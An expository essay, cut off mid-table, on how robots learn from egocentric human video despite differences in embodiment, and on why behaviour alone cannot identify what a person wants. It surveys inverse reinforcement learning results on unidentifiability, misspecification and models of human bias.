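Even a video that contained every fact the person was using would still show a human body. Suppose a robot with a two-fingered gripper on each arm is learning from a video of a woman unloading a dishwasher. Her body, sensors and possible movements, which researchers call her embodiment, differ from the robot's in ways that affect nearly everything in the recording.

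The robot's cameras show metal where the video of a person shows skin and sleeves, usually from a different height. A network trained on both kinds of picture can learn a separate skill for each, in which case the person's example never affects what the robot does.

She can also make movements that the robot can't. She holds three forks in one hand while picking up a fourth, and turns a glass over in her palm. The gripper can only open and close, although its wrist may turn further than hers.

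The video also leaves out touch and force. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of egocentric video aligned with body motion, finger movements and touch, but the largest collections of ordinary egocentric video contain 100,000 hours or more.

More training can teach a network to ignore the colour of a hand, but it can't add a third finger to a gripper. Information about force has to come from somewhere other than the video, such as the robot's own practice or a simulator. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how researchers now use simulation to teach robots delicate tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

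### From a person's movements to a robot's

The most direct answer is retargeting, which converts the person's posture into the closest one the robot can adopt. A typical version chooses the robot's joint angles q to minimise

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(q) − k pᵢ‖², with q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

Here pᵢ is the position of a point on the person's hand, such as a fingertip, measured from her wrist. fᵢ(q) is the position of the matching point on the robot's hand when its joints are at angles q, k allows for the difference in size, and the limits on q rule out angles the joints can't reach.

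Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, use software to locate 21 points on each hand in a video and convert them into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. They treat the arm more simply. If W is the position and orientation of the wrist, written as a matrix, the arm's action is

ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

which is the wrist's movement since the start of the clip. "Ten centimetres forward and a quarter turn" then means the same thing for a person and a robot, wherever the camera happens to be.

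Retargeting preserves the shape of a posture, but the shape isn't always what makes the posture work. Suppose the woman pinches a cork 2 centimetres wide, and the robot's hand is 20% larger than hers. Scaling up her posture puts the robot's fingertips 2.4 centimetres apart, and that 4-millimetre gap keeps it from gripping the cork. An error of the same size in the wrist's path to the cork would often do no harm.

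Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, avoid converting movements at all. They learn a reward from videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task. In their simulated sweeping task, a long stick can push all the debris into a goal zone at once, while a small gripper has to move it piece by piece. To train an image encoder φ, they take a frame from one agent's video, find the most similar frame in another agent's video, and then find the frame in the first video that most resembles that one. Training adjusts the encoder until this round trip ends where it started. How much debris is in the zone is a good basis for matching frames, and the shape of the agent is a bad one. The reward is

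r(o) = −‖φ(o) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average encoding of the videos' final frames and κ is a scaling constant. A new agent then uses reinforcement learning to find its own way of earning this reward. Zakka and colleagues found that the reward also worked for body shapes that were absent from the training videos. However, the agent needs a lot of practice, and somebody has to collect videos that all show the same task and end in success.

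Another approach is to describe human and robot movements in one format and train a single policy on both. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) uses words as the format. Its software turns one second of hand or gripper movement into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm" or "close gripper". The part of the policy that processes images and language learns to predict these phrases, and a separate module learns the robot's commands. On five real tasks, with a two-armed robot unlike any in the training data, the policy completed 80.1% of each task on average, 44.9 percentage points more than the strongest policy that used another format.

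Zha and colleagues also train the policy on written reasons for each movement, and they say that people and robots share "motion intent" even where their low-level actions differ. This intent is narrow. In their example of someone kneading dough, the reason covers pulling the dough against the bowl to deform it, but not what she is baking or for whom.

The remaining approach is to predict how the scene will change, since a plate ends up on the shelf whether a person or a robot puts it there. World-action models predict future video together with the actions that lead to it. But a model can often predict the next frame from details of the kitchen in the video, which won't help a robot elsewhere. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, therefore show the model one person's demonstration and make it predict another person's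 movements and future frames, often in a different place. They pair clips by the shape of the movement and largely ignore its size, so a long reach can match a short one. After further training on robot data, success on a robot benchmark rose from 40.9% to 68.3% with one video model and from 59.8% to 77.7% with another.

### A rule that only people had shown

In December 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published an unusually clear test of whether a robot can learn part of a task's goal from human video. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For each of four tasks, they recorded people to supply something missing from their robot recordings.

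| Task | Shown only in the human video | Human video | Score, robot data only | Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The people wore a camera on the head and a small one on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on each hand, and the researchers used the palm and two fingers to define a position and angle comparable to those of a robot's gripper. They also described in short text what each arm was doing. The model learned to predict both the movements and the text from equal parts human and robot recordings. The researchers used no special step to make the human and robot recordings look alike.

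The videos had no labels for when the person's hand opened or closed, because it is hard to judge from video how open a hand is while it holds something. The robot learned when to grip from robot data alone.

In the egg task, the robot already knew how to pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but none of its own recordings showed sorting, so it distributed the eggs more or less at random. With the human video, it placed about four more eggs correctly on average. The robot therefore learned something about the result people wanted and achieved it with its own gripper.

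Kareer and colleagues ran the egg test without having the model write out its next subtask, so the rule must have affected the movements directly. The subtask text may still have helped during training, because the same network learned to predict it.

The egg result is limited in two ways. The score counts eggs in the correct carton, so as long as the cartons stay in the same places, a robot that has learned "dark eggs go on the left" will do as well as one that has grasped the idea of sorting. The people in the videos were also demonstrating on purpose, repeating each task on request and keeping their hands in view of the camera. Kareer and colleagues expect large collections of video of people going about their day to become available, but did not test any.

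They then repeated the experiments with models that had seen less variety in their earlier robot training. Adding human video didn't help models with none of that training, or with only a quarter of the variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, it didn't help even at half the variety and may have made the robot worse. Clear gains appeared at three quarters, and they grew when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot. On the egg task, more varied robot training hardly improved sorting by itself, as one would expect if no robot recording contained the rule, but it made the five hours of human video much more useful.

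Kareer and colleagues attribute the transfer to varied training, which they say leads the model to represent human and robot scenes in the same way. When they plotted the model's internal features, the two kinds of data formed separate clusters in models without robot training and overlapped more as the variety increased. This fits their explanation, though it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the transfer. The 14 hours of human video helped only a model that had already learned from a great many robot recordings with real action labels.

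Human video worked nearly as well as a comparable amount of new data from the robot itself on the egg and dresser tasks, but the robot's own data was clearly better for table clearing. For that task, the researchers also tried 7.45 hours of recordings from a different robot arm, which helped in much the same way as the human video, so for this purpose a person may be much like another unfamiliar type of robot.

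In tests with the spice rack and the dresser, the robot needed human data for both the text and the movements. When only the text-writing part had trained on human video, it wrote sensible subtasks that the movement part carried out incorrectly. When told to pick up a spice bottle, the robot sometimes reached for one that was already on the tray.

### Wrists, fingertips and grasps

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the parts of a movement separately, because a single success rate doesn't show which parts the robot learned from people. They trained a vision-language-action model and a world-action model on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of egocentric video with tracked hands. The robot data and the number of training steps stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the additional human video.

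| | Vision-language-action model | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in wrist translation error, real robot | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Fall in wrist translation error, simulated robot | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Simulated task success, 1% of human video | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| Simulated task success, all human video | 43.8% | 45.4% |

Wrist translation is how far and in what direction the wrist moves. Errors in wrist rotation and in fingertip position and angle did not consistently shrink as the amount of human video increased. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand-tracking errors obscure small movements more easily than large ones. They add that once a hand touches something, a tiny difference in posture changes which part of the finger makes contact, and that a robot hand may need to adjust differently from a human hand to keep its grip.

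The gains in task success are smaller than they may look in the table. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so the two models gained 13 and 14 successes. Chance could plausibly explain either gain on its own, but it is reassuring that both models improved and that their wrist errors also fell.

Detailed captions also reduced the error in wrist translation. Shortening each caption to a verb and an object made both models predict the robot's movements less accurately. Dividing the recordings into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal and a visible end, helped as well. So a description of what the person was doing seems to make their movements more useful to the robot, but a person or a machine has to write that description.

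Zhai, Zeng and colleagues similarly argue in *Imitating What Works* that human videos are a good source for what to do with an object after picking it up, but a poorer one for the grasp itself, especially if the robot's hand isn't like a person's. They leave the grasp to a separate program that proposes stable ways of holding the object. A stable grasp can still be wrong for the task, for instance if it prevents the robot from pouring from a jug. Their method therefore tries out grasps in a simulator, together with the movement from the human video, and labels the ones that allow the movement. The robot learns from those labels which grasps suit the task, without any robot demonstrations.

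### With and without tracked hands

Most of these results depend on knowing where the person's hands were. A hand track substitutes for an action label because it records what the demonstrator did, apart from the forces, and a policy can learn to predict it by ordinary behavioural cloning. Truly action-free video has only the pictures, perhaps with a description.

The largest published gains come from video with tracked hands. Zheng and colleagues trained on 20,854 hours of it. Software estimated most of the hand positions, while 829 hours came from a headset that tracks hands more accurately. As they increased the data from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error in predicting people's wrist and hand movements followed an almost perfect straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

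error ≈ A − B log₁₀(hours)

so each tenfold increase reduced the error by the same amount. Over the same range, NVIDIA reports, robots' average task completion more than doubled. The five tasks included separating one playing card from a deck and unscrewing a bottle cap, which take skilled fingers.

That seems to conflict with what Yuan and colleagues found about fingertips, but the two studies barely overlap in scale. Yuan and colleagues' full collection is smaller than the second-smallest one Zheng and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues also trained each robot on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of the task, which could have taught it the finger movements after the human video taught it where to put its hand. The error they report combines wrist and fingers in one number, so it can't show whether this happened.

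The best results came from adding a small collection in which people and robots did similar tasks at matching tables, filmed by cameras arranged the same way. It had about 50 hours of people and only four of robots. The human training also helped a different robot with three-fingered hands, raising its success rate by more than 30 points on both tasks tested, so the benefit evidently wasn't limited to the 22-jointed hand used for retargeting.

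*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extends this work to 50,000 hours, with hand motion and descriptions, and trains a world-action model on human data alone before any robot data. After further training on robots, success in unfamiliar settings again rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of human video, and faster when the video covered more tasks and places. The collections are still growing. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of its million-hour Human-1M, with head and hand tracking and descriptions (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). LightwheelAI plans another 90,000 hours, with 3D hand positions, for *EgoStandard*.

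*Egocentric-100K* is closer to action-free video. It has 100,405 hours of silent footage from head-mounted cameras worn by manual workers, about seven hours per worker. Anyone who wants hand positions has to estimate them from the video. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's DreamDojo, a model that simulates robots, instead used latent actions to learn from 44,000 hours of human video.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) tests how much a robot policy can gain from action-free video without guessing the missing actions. The model has a shared network that processes images and instructions, and two modules that use its output. One predicts the robot's actions and learns only from robot data. The other predicts features of a future frame and learns from both robot and human video. The researchers remove this second module before the robot acts, so people's behaviour can influence the robot only through the shared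 network.

Their first attempt, training on nearly 4,000 hours of raw video from Ego4D, gave lower success than training on robot data alone. They then discarded clips with too much camera movement or no clearly visible hand, and training on the remaining 975 hours raised success above the robot-only level. With a different, already edited collection, they increased the amount of human video from zero to 1,500 hours. Success on the standard simulated tasks hardly changed, but it rose steadily on versions with changes such as different lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

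The choice of what to predict made a large difference. Success on the altered tasks was 76.2% when the model predicted features from an image model trained to recognise content, and 60.0% when it predicted a compressed version of the picture itself. Yuan and colleagues' results may help explain this. Human and robot features moved closer together in their vision-language-action model as the amount of human video increased, but not in their world-action model. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a model must keep track of whether a hand is human or mechanical to generate the next frame.

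On a real two-armed robot, the *Ego Guidance* policy succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, compared with 22 for π0.5. This is a respectable result, because the policy was trained on less robot data than π0.5. But *Ego Guidance* did not test a version without human video on the real robot, so it isn't possible to say how much the video contributed. Most of the policy's failures happened during grasping.

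No experiment here compares tracked and action-free versions of the same video on the same robot. Judging from separate results, action-free video mainly helps a robot cope with scenes that look different, while video with tracked hands also helps it learn where to move. Neither has yet proved a reliable way to teach grasping.

Both kinds of project discard most of the footage of ordinary life they start with. Yuan and colleagues kept about a tenth of 18,000 hours, and *Ego Guidance* kept a quarter of Ego4D. Filters like these tend to remove footage of searches, such as the one for the tea, because the camera moves a lot and there may be no hand in view.

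### What should the robot copy?

Suppose the woman carries six glasses to the table in two trips of three, and the robot has a tray that could hold all six. The video would look the same whether she made two trips because her hands can't hold more than three glasses or because the glasses belonged to her grandmother and she didn't want to risk them all at once. The robot should copy the two trips only in the second case.

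Inverse planning can take this into account, but only if the demonstrator model includes her body. Say the learner starts out giving even odds that she is being careful. Someone who could carry all six would make two trips 90% of the time if she were being careful and 10% of the time if she weren't. A learner that assumes she could have carried all six will conclude that she is being careful with 90% confidence:

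0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A learner that accounts for her being able to hold only three will stay at 50%, because she would have made two trips either way. A learner that assumes the demonstrator has the robot's abilities will mistake her limits for preferences. Gergely and colleagues thought that infants avoid a similar mistake when they don't copy an odd method that an adult uses because her hands are busy, though later experiments cast doubt on that.

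The robot methods described here mostly don't take into account why she made two trips. Retargeting and shared action formats train the robot to reproduce her movements, so they favour two trips whatever her reason was. *XIRL* bases its reward on how close the scene is to the finished one, so it gives the robot no particular reason to make two trips, even if she was being careful. Her caution would count only if it showed in the picture, for example if a glass broke when she wasn't careful. Written reasons like those in *EgoLAP* could in principle record why she made two trips, but whoever writes them has to know that first.

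Watching people with different bodies would help. If a waiter who can easily carry six glasses also takes three at a time, the glasses are probably precious. If he takes all six, the woman probably made two trips more because of the size of her hands. But nearly everybody shares some limits. People switch on the light before they look for something in a dark cellar, and even a million hours of video won't show whether they would want a robot that can find its way in the dark to switch it on too.

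## Does behaviour determine what a person wants, even in principle?

Suppose the problems described so far were solved, so that a learner had a record of everything the person did, knew and was physically able to do. Suppose it could also predict what she would do in situations nobody recorded. It could still be wrong about what she wants, because different wants can produce the same behaviour.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, a problem Ng and Russell described in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. If a person gets the same reward whatever happens, all her options are equally good for her, so the hypothesis that she doesn't care about anything fits every recording of her perfectly.

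Their theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, describes all the reward functions that fit. Let R be a list with one reward for each state, and π the policy the person follows. Then π is optimal for R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the person's policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is below 1. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state, so the condition means that she could never do better by swapping one of her actions for another. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, and infinitely many other choices of R usually do too.

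### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of these lists differ only in their units. If R fits, so does αR + c for any positive α and any constant c. Someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 200 and 100, or at 7 and 6.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies every reward by a positive number. The second moves reward earlier or later, at the rate set by the discount factor. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

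Other reward functions fit the recordings equally well but imply different behaviour elsewhere, and that difference can do real harm. Suppose a woman lives in a town laid out as a grid. Every day she walks one square from home to a café, then one more to the library, where she stays. She may care only about the library, which is worth 10 to her for each time step she spends there, or she may also like the café, at 4 per step. Her discount factor is 0.9. Then the street between the café and the library closes, and the only other route to the library is 12 squares long.

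| | Café worth 0 | Café worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Street open | Goes to the library | Goes to the library |
| Street closed | Walks 12 squares to the library | Stays in the café |

In the bottom right cell, staying in the café is worth 36 in total, and the long walk to the library is worth only 28. Both reward functions fit any number of recordings made while the street was open. But an assistant that adopted the first one would send her on a long walk she doesn't want. Amin and Singh use a similar grid to make the same point.

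### The man who hates tea

The café example assumes that the woman does what is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could conclude without assuming anything about how well people pursue what they want. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, the process that turns wants into actions:

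π = p(R)

Here R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy that p produces from R. The planner includes all of a person's skills, habits and biases. The learner has complete access to π but has to infer both p and R.

Any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, described by a policy π, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. For example, at least four explanations fit the man who opened the wrong cupboard before he found his tea.

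| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Tea | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| To avoid tea | The reverse of sensibly, so he does what a tea lover would do |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits |
| To make exactly the movements he makes | He always does whatever pays best at that moment |

The two reversals in the second row cancel out. The planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R.

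These explanations predict the same behaviour in every kitchen he could enter, including the one in the video, so watching him for longer can't distinguish between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't help here. They measure how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. If you take the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward fitting the man's behaviour, and add an instruction to run the planner on the reward, you get a program for the behaviour itself. A little more code turns that into "he wants nothing and does this" or "he wants to do exactly this". These strange explanations are therefore only slightly longer than the shortest one. Similarly, the explanation that the man hates tea is hardly longer than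 the explanation that he loves it, since it adds only two minus signs.

The sensible explanation probably needs a lot of extra code to specify exactly how the man falls short of perfect planning. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

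Suppose the behaviour takes a million bits to write down, the habits explanation takes 100 bits more than that, and the sensible explanation takes 10,000 bits more. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. The habits explanation therefore starts 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one, and no evidence will change that ratio, because both explanations fit every observation equally well.

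Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. A proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", and anyone who had that definition would have nearly solved the problem. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

They also consider how much a machine could lose by acting on the wrong explanation. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for the person's true reward function. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy π the machine might choose,

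max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

So there is always some reward function that the learner can't rule out and under which the machine loses at least half as much as it possibly could. For example, suppose its owner values one of two options at 1 and the other at −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. If it always picks the same one, it may lose 2 every time, the most it could lose. If it flips a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever option the owner prefers, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss.

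### How good does the demonstrator model have to be?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in an online essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks nobody knows how such a learner could produce even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. People make mistakes, so the learner needs a model of their mistakes. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't provide one, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. A crude model may be good enough for a machine that does roughly what people do, but a machine meant to do better than people has to identify which parts of their behaviour to leave out.

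Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct demonstrator model doesn't always give a nearly correct reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that the rankings are unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

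A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a woman can go out for the evening or stay in. Going out is worth 0.5 more to her than staying in, and it makes no difference to her next morning, so she goes out. Her discount factor is 0.90 per day, but the learner believes it is 0.89. The learner could then infer that the evening is worth 89.5 and that the next morning, perhaps because of a hangover, is worth −100:

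89.5 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.5

This explains her choice exactly as well as the truth does. But with her real discount factor the total is

89.5 − 0.90 × 100 = −0.5

so a machine that combined the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would keep her at home. If the two rewards were 899.5 and −1,000, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would be enough to do this.

In practice, a learner would need an unusual reason to infer such a severe hangover. The theorem is about the worst case, which Skalse and Abate suggest a learner might avoid by considering only some kinds of reward function. Whoever chooses those kinds then has to be sure that they include the true reward function.

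Small errors in measuring the behaviour itself can also be serious. Someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, yet telling them apart would take an enormous number of recordings. Ruling out such weak preferences doesn't solve the problem in general, because a reward function can contain large numbers that nearly cancel out, as in the hangover example.

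Many demonstrator models assume that people are more likely to choose better options, and include a parameter for how reliably they do so. Getting that parameter wrong is a common but harmless error, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

### What else goes missing without the actions?

The results so far all give the learner the person's actions. Without them, it can no longer see differences in effort.

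Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. Both fields often use the same model of noisy choice, in which

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / λ

Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows, and λ is the amount of noise. Suppose a is a loose grip on a jar and b is a firm one, and both get the jar to the table in the same way. Everything that follows is the same, so Q differs only because of the effort. If a woman grips loosely 80% of the time and firmly 20%, a learner with her action labels can work out that the extra effort of a firm grip lowers Q by λ log 4, or about 1.4λ.

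A learner with only the video sees the jar reach the table every time. It would see the same if she gripped firmly 80% of the time, so it learns nothing about how much she minds the effort.

Chance causes a different problem. A learner with action labels can count what happens after each action and so find out how often it goes wrong, which is how Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the effects of actions. A learner without labels sees only the mixture. Suppose tea leaves end up on the floor in 10% of clips of people filling teapots. Let q be the chance that ordinary pouring goes wrong, and p the share of people who tip the leaves out on purpose. All the learner knows is that

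p + (1 − p)q = 0.1

This holds if nobody spills tea on purpose and pouring goes wrong one time in ten, but also if pouring never goes wrong and one person in ten wants tea on the floor. Anyone watching would reject the second explanation at once, but only because of what they already know about tins and people. Given q = 0.1 from another source, the learner could infer that p is zero.

A learner can recover much more if it assumes that people care only about states, meaning how things turn out, and not about the actions they take to get there. In the simplest case, the world is deterministic and the video shows the complete state. The learner can then work out the action from each pair of consecutive frames, or at least narrow it down to actions with identical results. A person who cares only about states is indifferent between those actions, so the learner loses nothing by not having the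 labels, as long as it knows what else the person could have done.

Rawat and Rust describe a theorem by Fu and colleagues that applies to this kind of world. It shows that a learner can separate the reward for being in a state from the value of what that state leads to, and so recover the reward up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the learner observes the actions, but under these conditions the frames should supply the same information.

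State-only inference can also work when chance plays a part. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, fit a reward function r_θ by adjusting its parameters θ to make the person's actions as probable as possible. They show that the direction in which to adjust θ is

E_person[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_model[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)]

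The first average is over the person's behaviour, and the second is over the behaviour of a noisy planner with the current reward function, r_θ. If r_θ ignores actions, computing the first average requires only the states the person visited. The learner can then raise the reward of states she visits more often than the planner does and lower the reward of states she visits less often, without knowing her actions.

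To compute the second average, though, the learner needs to know or simulate what each possible action would lead to, and the clips of teapots don't include that information. All this also depends on the assumption that people care only about states, which rules out anyone who minds effort. Rawat and Rust say this assumption rarely holds in economics, where the value of a choice usually depends on the action as well as the state.

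### Watching the same person in different situations

A more varied record can settle questions like the one about the café. Suppose a learner could open and close streets, and found that the woman walks to the library when it is nine squares away but goes to the café when the library is ten squares away. The café must then be worth between 39% and 43% as much to her as the library. This range still depends on the discount factor the learner assumes, and with a factor of 0.95 it would be 63% to 66%.

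Amin and Singh show that a learner with complete control over the environment needs few experiments. It first finds the person's best and worst states by having her choose between pairs of states, testing many pairs in each environment. For every other state, it then offers her a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. It measures how much she values the state by adjusting the odds until she is almost indifferent. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough.

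In a more realistic version, a simulated agent moved around a ten-by-ten maze and the learner could choose only where to put walls. With a single maze, even the best combination of method and settings tested got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

Nobody can change the circumstances of people in archived videos, though circumstances sometimes change anyway, as when a street closes. More often, the different situations in an archive involve different people, and a learner that combines them has to assume that those people all want the same things.

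Noisy choices help as well. If a person always takes her best option, the learner never finds out how close the second best came. Cao and colleagues assume that she chooses according to the noisy model above, which they derive by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to her reward. They prove that the reward functions that fit her behaviour are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

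where s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. In other words, the learner is free to decide how valuable it is for her to be in each state, and the formula will supply rewards to match. With n states there are n unknown numbers left over, however long it watches. If v is zero everywhere, the result is a person who lives entirely in the moment and enjoys each action according to how often she does it, much like the man who wanted to make exactly the movements he made.

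But the learner can recover a person's reward function up to a constant if it sees her act in two environments that are different enough, or with two different discount factors. A wrong reward function that happens to fit the first case will fail in the second.

Neither result rules out the man who hates tea, because both assume that a person is trying to get more reward rather than less. If he hates tea but plans to get as little reward as possible, he would make the same choices in every maze and every gamble as a man who likes tea and plans to get as much as possible.

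### Can a learner borrow assumptions from people?

If the demonstrator model matters so much, a learner might try to learn it too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network as the planner. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the network must either train on some tasks where the reward is already known or start out close to rational and then adapt to the person's behaviour.

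Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the work a promising first try. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because both kinds of help contain information that didn't come from watching behaviour. For example, a planner that has to start out nearly rational is unlikely to end up always doing the opposite of what the person wants.

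People seem to rely on similar help. They routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. Inverse planning already makes one such assumption, that people pursue their goals reasonably well.

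Economists have worked like this for decades. Rawat and Rust explain that a common method is to set an anchor, a fixed reward for one option in every state. For instance, Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied readers of serialised fiction and assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. They could then infer the value of reading another episode from how often people did so. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

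Models of this kind can make good predictions. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group correctly predicted how the treatment group would behave. Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Some predictions don't require the learner to find the right reward function, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same prediction.

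This is good evidence that the assumptions are useful in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence that they are true. Travellers who hate fast routes but choose the routes they like least would have taken the same 110 million trips. Nobody seriously believes that explanation, and it is fine to ignore it when recommending routes. It is harder to decide between explanations when reasonable people disagree about whether somebody made a mistake. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who plan imperfectly, or on distinguishing bad planning from false beliefs.

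A learner that uses people's assumptions must also choose whose to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambling. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers, so a learner could get two different models of the demonstrator from the same person, depending on whether that person had heard the argument.

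## When does what people do differ from what they want?

When a beginner at chess leaves her queen undefended, people watching don't assume she wanted to lose it. A learner that assumes rational choice would have to infer that she did, or treat the move as random noise. Behaviour alone can't disprove either explanation, but psychologists and economists know a lot about why people fall short of what they want. People may lack the skill, believe something false, act on habit or impulse, or not have the option they would have chosen.

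### Skill and belief

Random noise is a poor substitute for a model of skill. Suppose a learner applies the formula for noisy choice to cooking, as if the cook had chosen the result. A beginner burns the rice three times in ten and a professional one time in a hundred. The learner infers that the beginner prefers unburnt rice by λ log(7/3), or about 0.85λ, and the professional by λ log 99, or about 4.6λ. It concludes that the beginner minds burnt rice less than a fifth as much as the professional does, although the two differ only in how much they have practiced. An assistant that relied on this estimate would take less care to avoid burning the beginner's rice.

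*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm meant to automate a radiologist's work. The algorithm learns to predict the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, but its designers want the diagnoses radiologists would make on reflection. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of tumour, the algorithm will learn to overlook it too.

A person's false beliefs can mislead a learner even when the person acts competently. Suppose a man walks past two cafés to a noodle shop, finds that it closed last week, and eats at the vegetarian place next door. A learner that assumes he already knew about the closure will conclude that he prefers the vegetarian place to both cafés.

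### The walker and the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for both false beliefs and temptation. It observes imaginary people walking around a small grid to find a meal at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop.

Alice sets off along the shortest path to a café. On the way she passes the farther of a doughnut chain's two branches, goes in and eats there. Wanting doughnuts doesn't explain this well, because the other branch was closer, and neither does wanting the café, because she never got there. A learner that assumes people choose rationally can only treat her behavior as noise.

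Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of something d steps away by

1 + kd

where k measures their impatience. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. To see how this could produce Alice's walk, suppose that k is 1, that eating at the café is worth 12 to her, and that a doughnut is worth 10 at once and −6 a step later, when she regrets it.

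| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut branch | Farther doughnut branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 (4 steps away) | 0.8 (5 steps away) | 1.5 (7 steps away) |
| At the farther branch's door | Behind her | 7.0 | 4.0 (2 steps away) |

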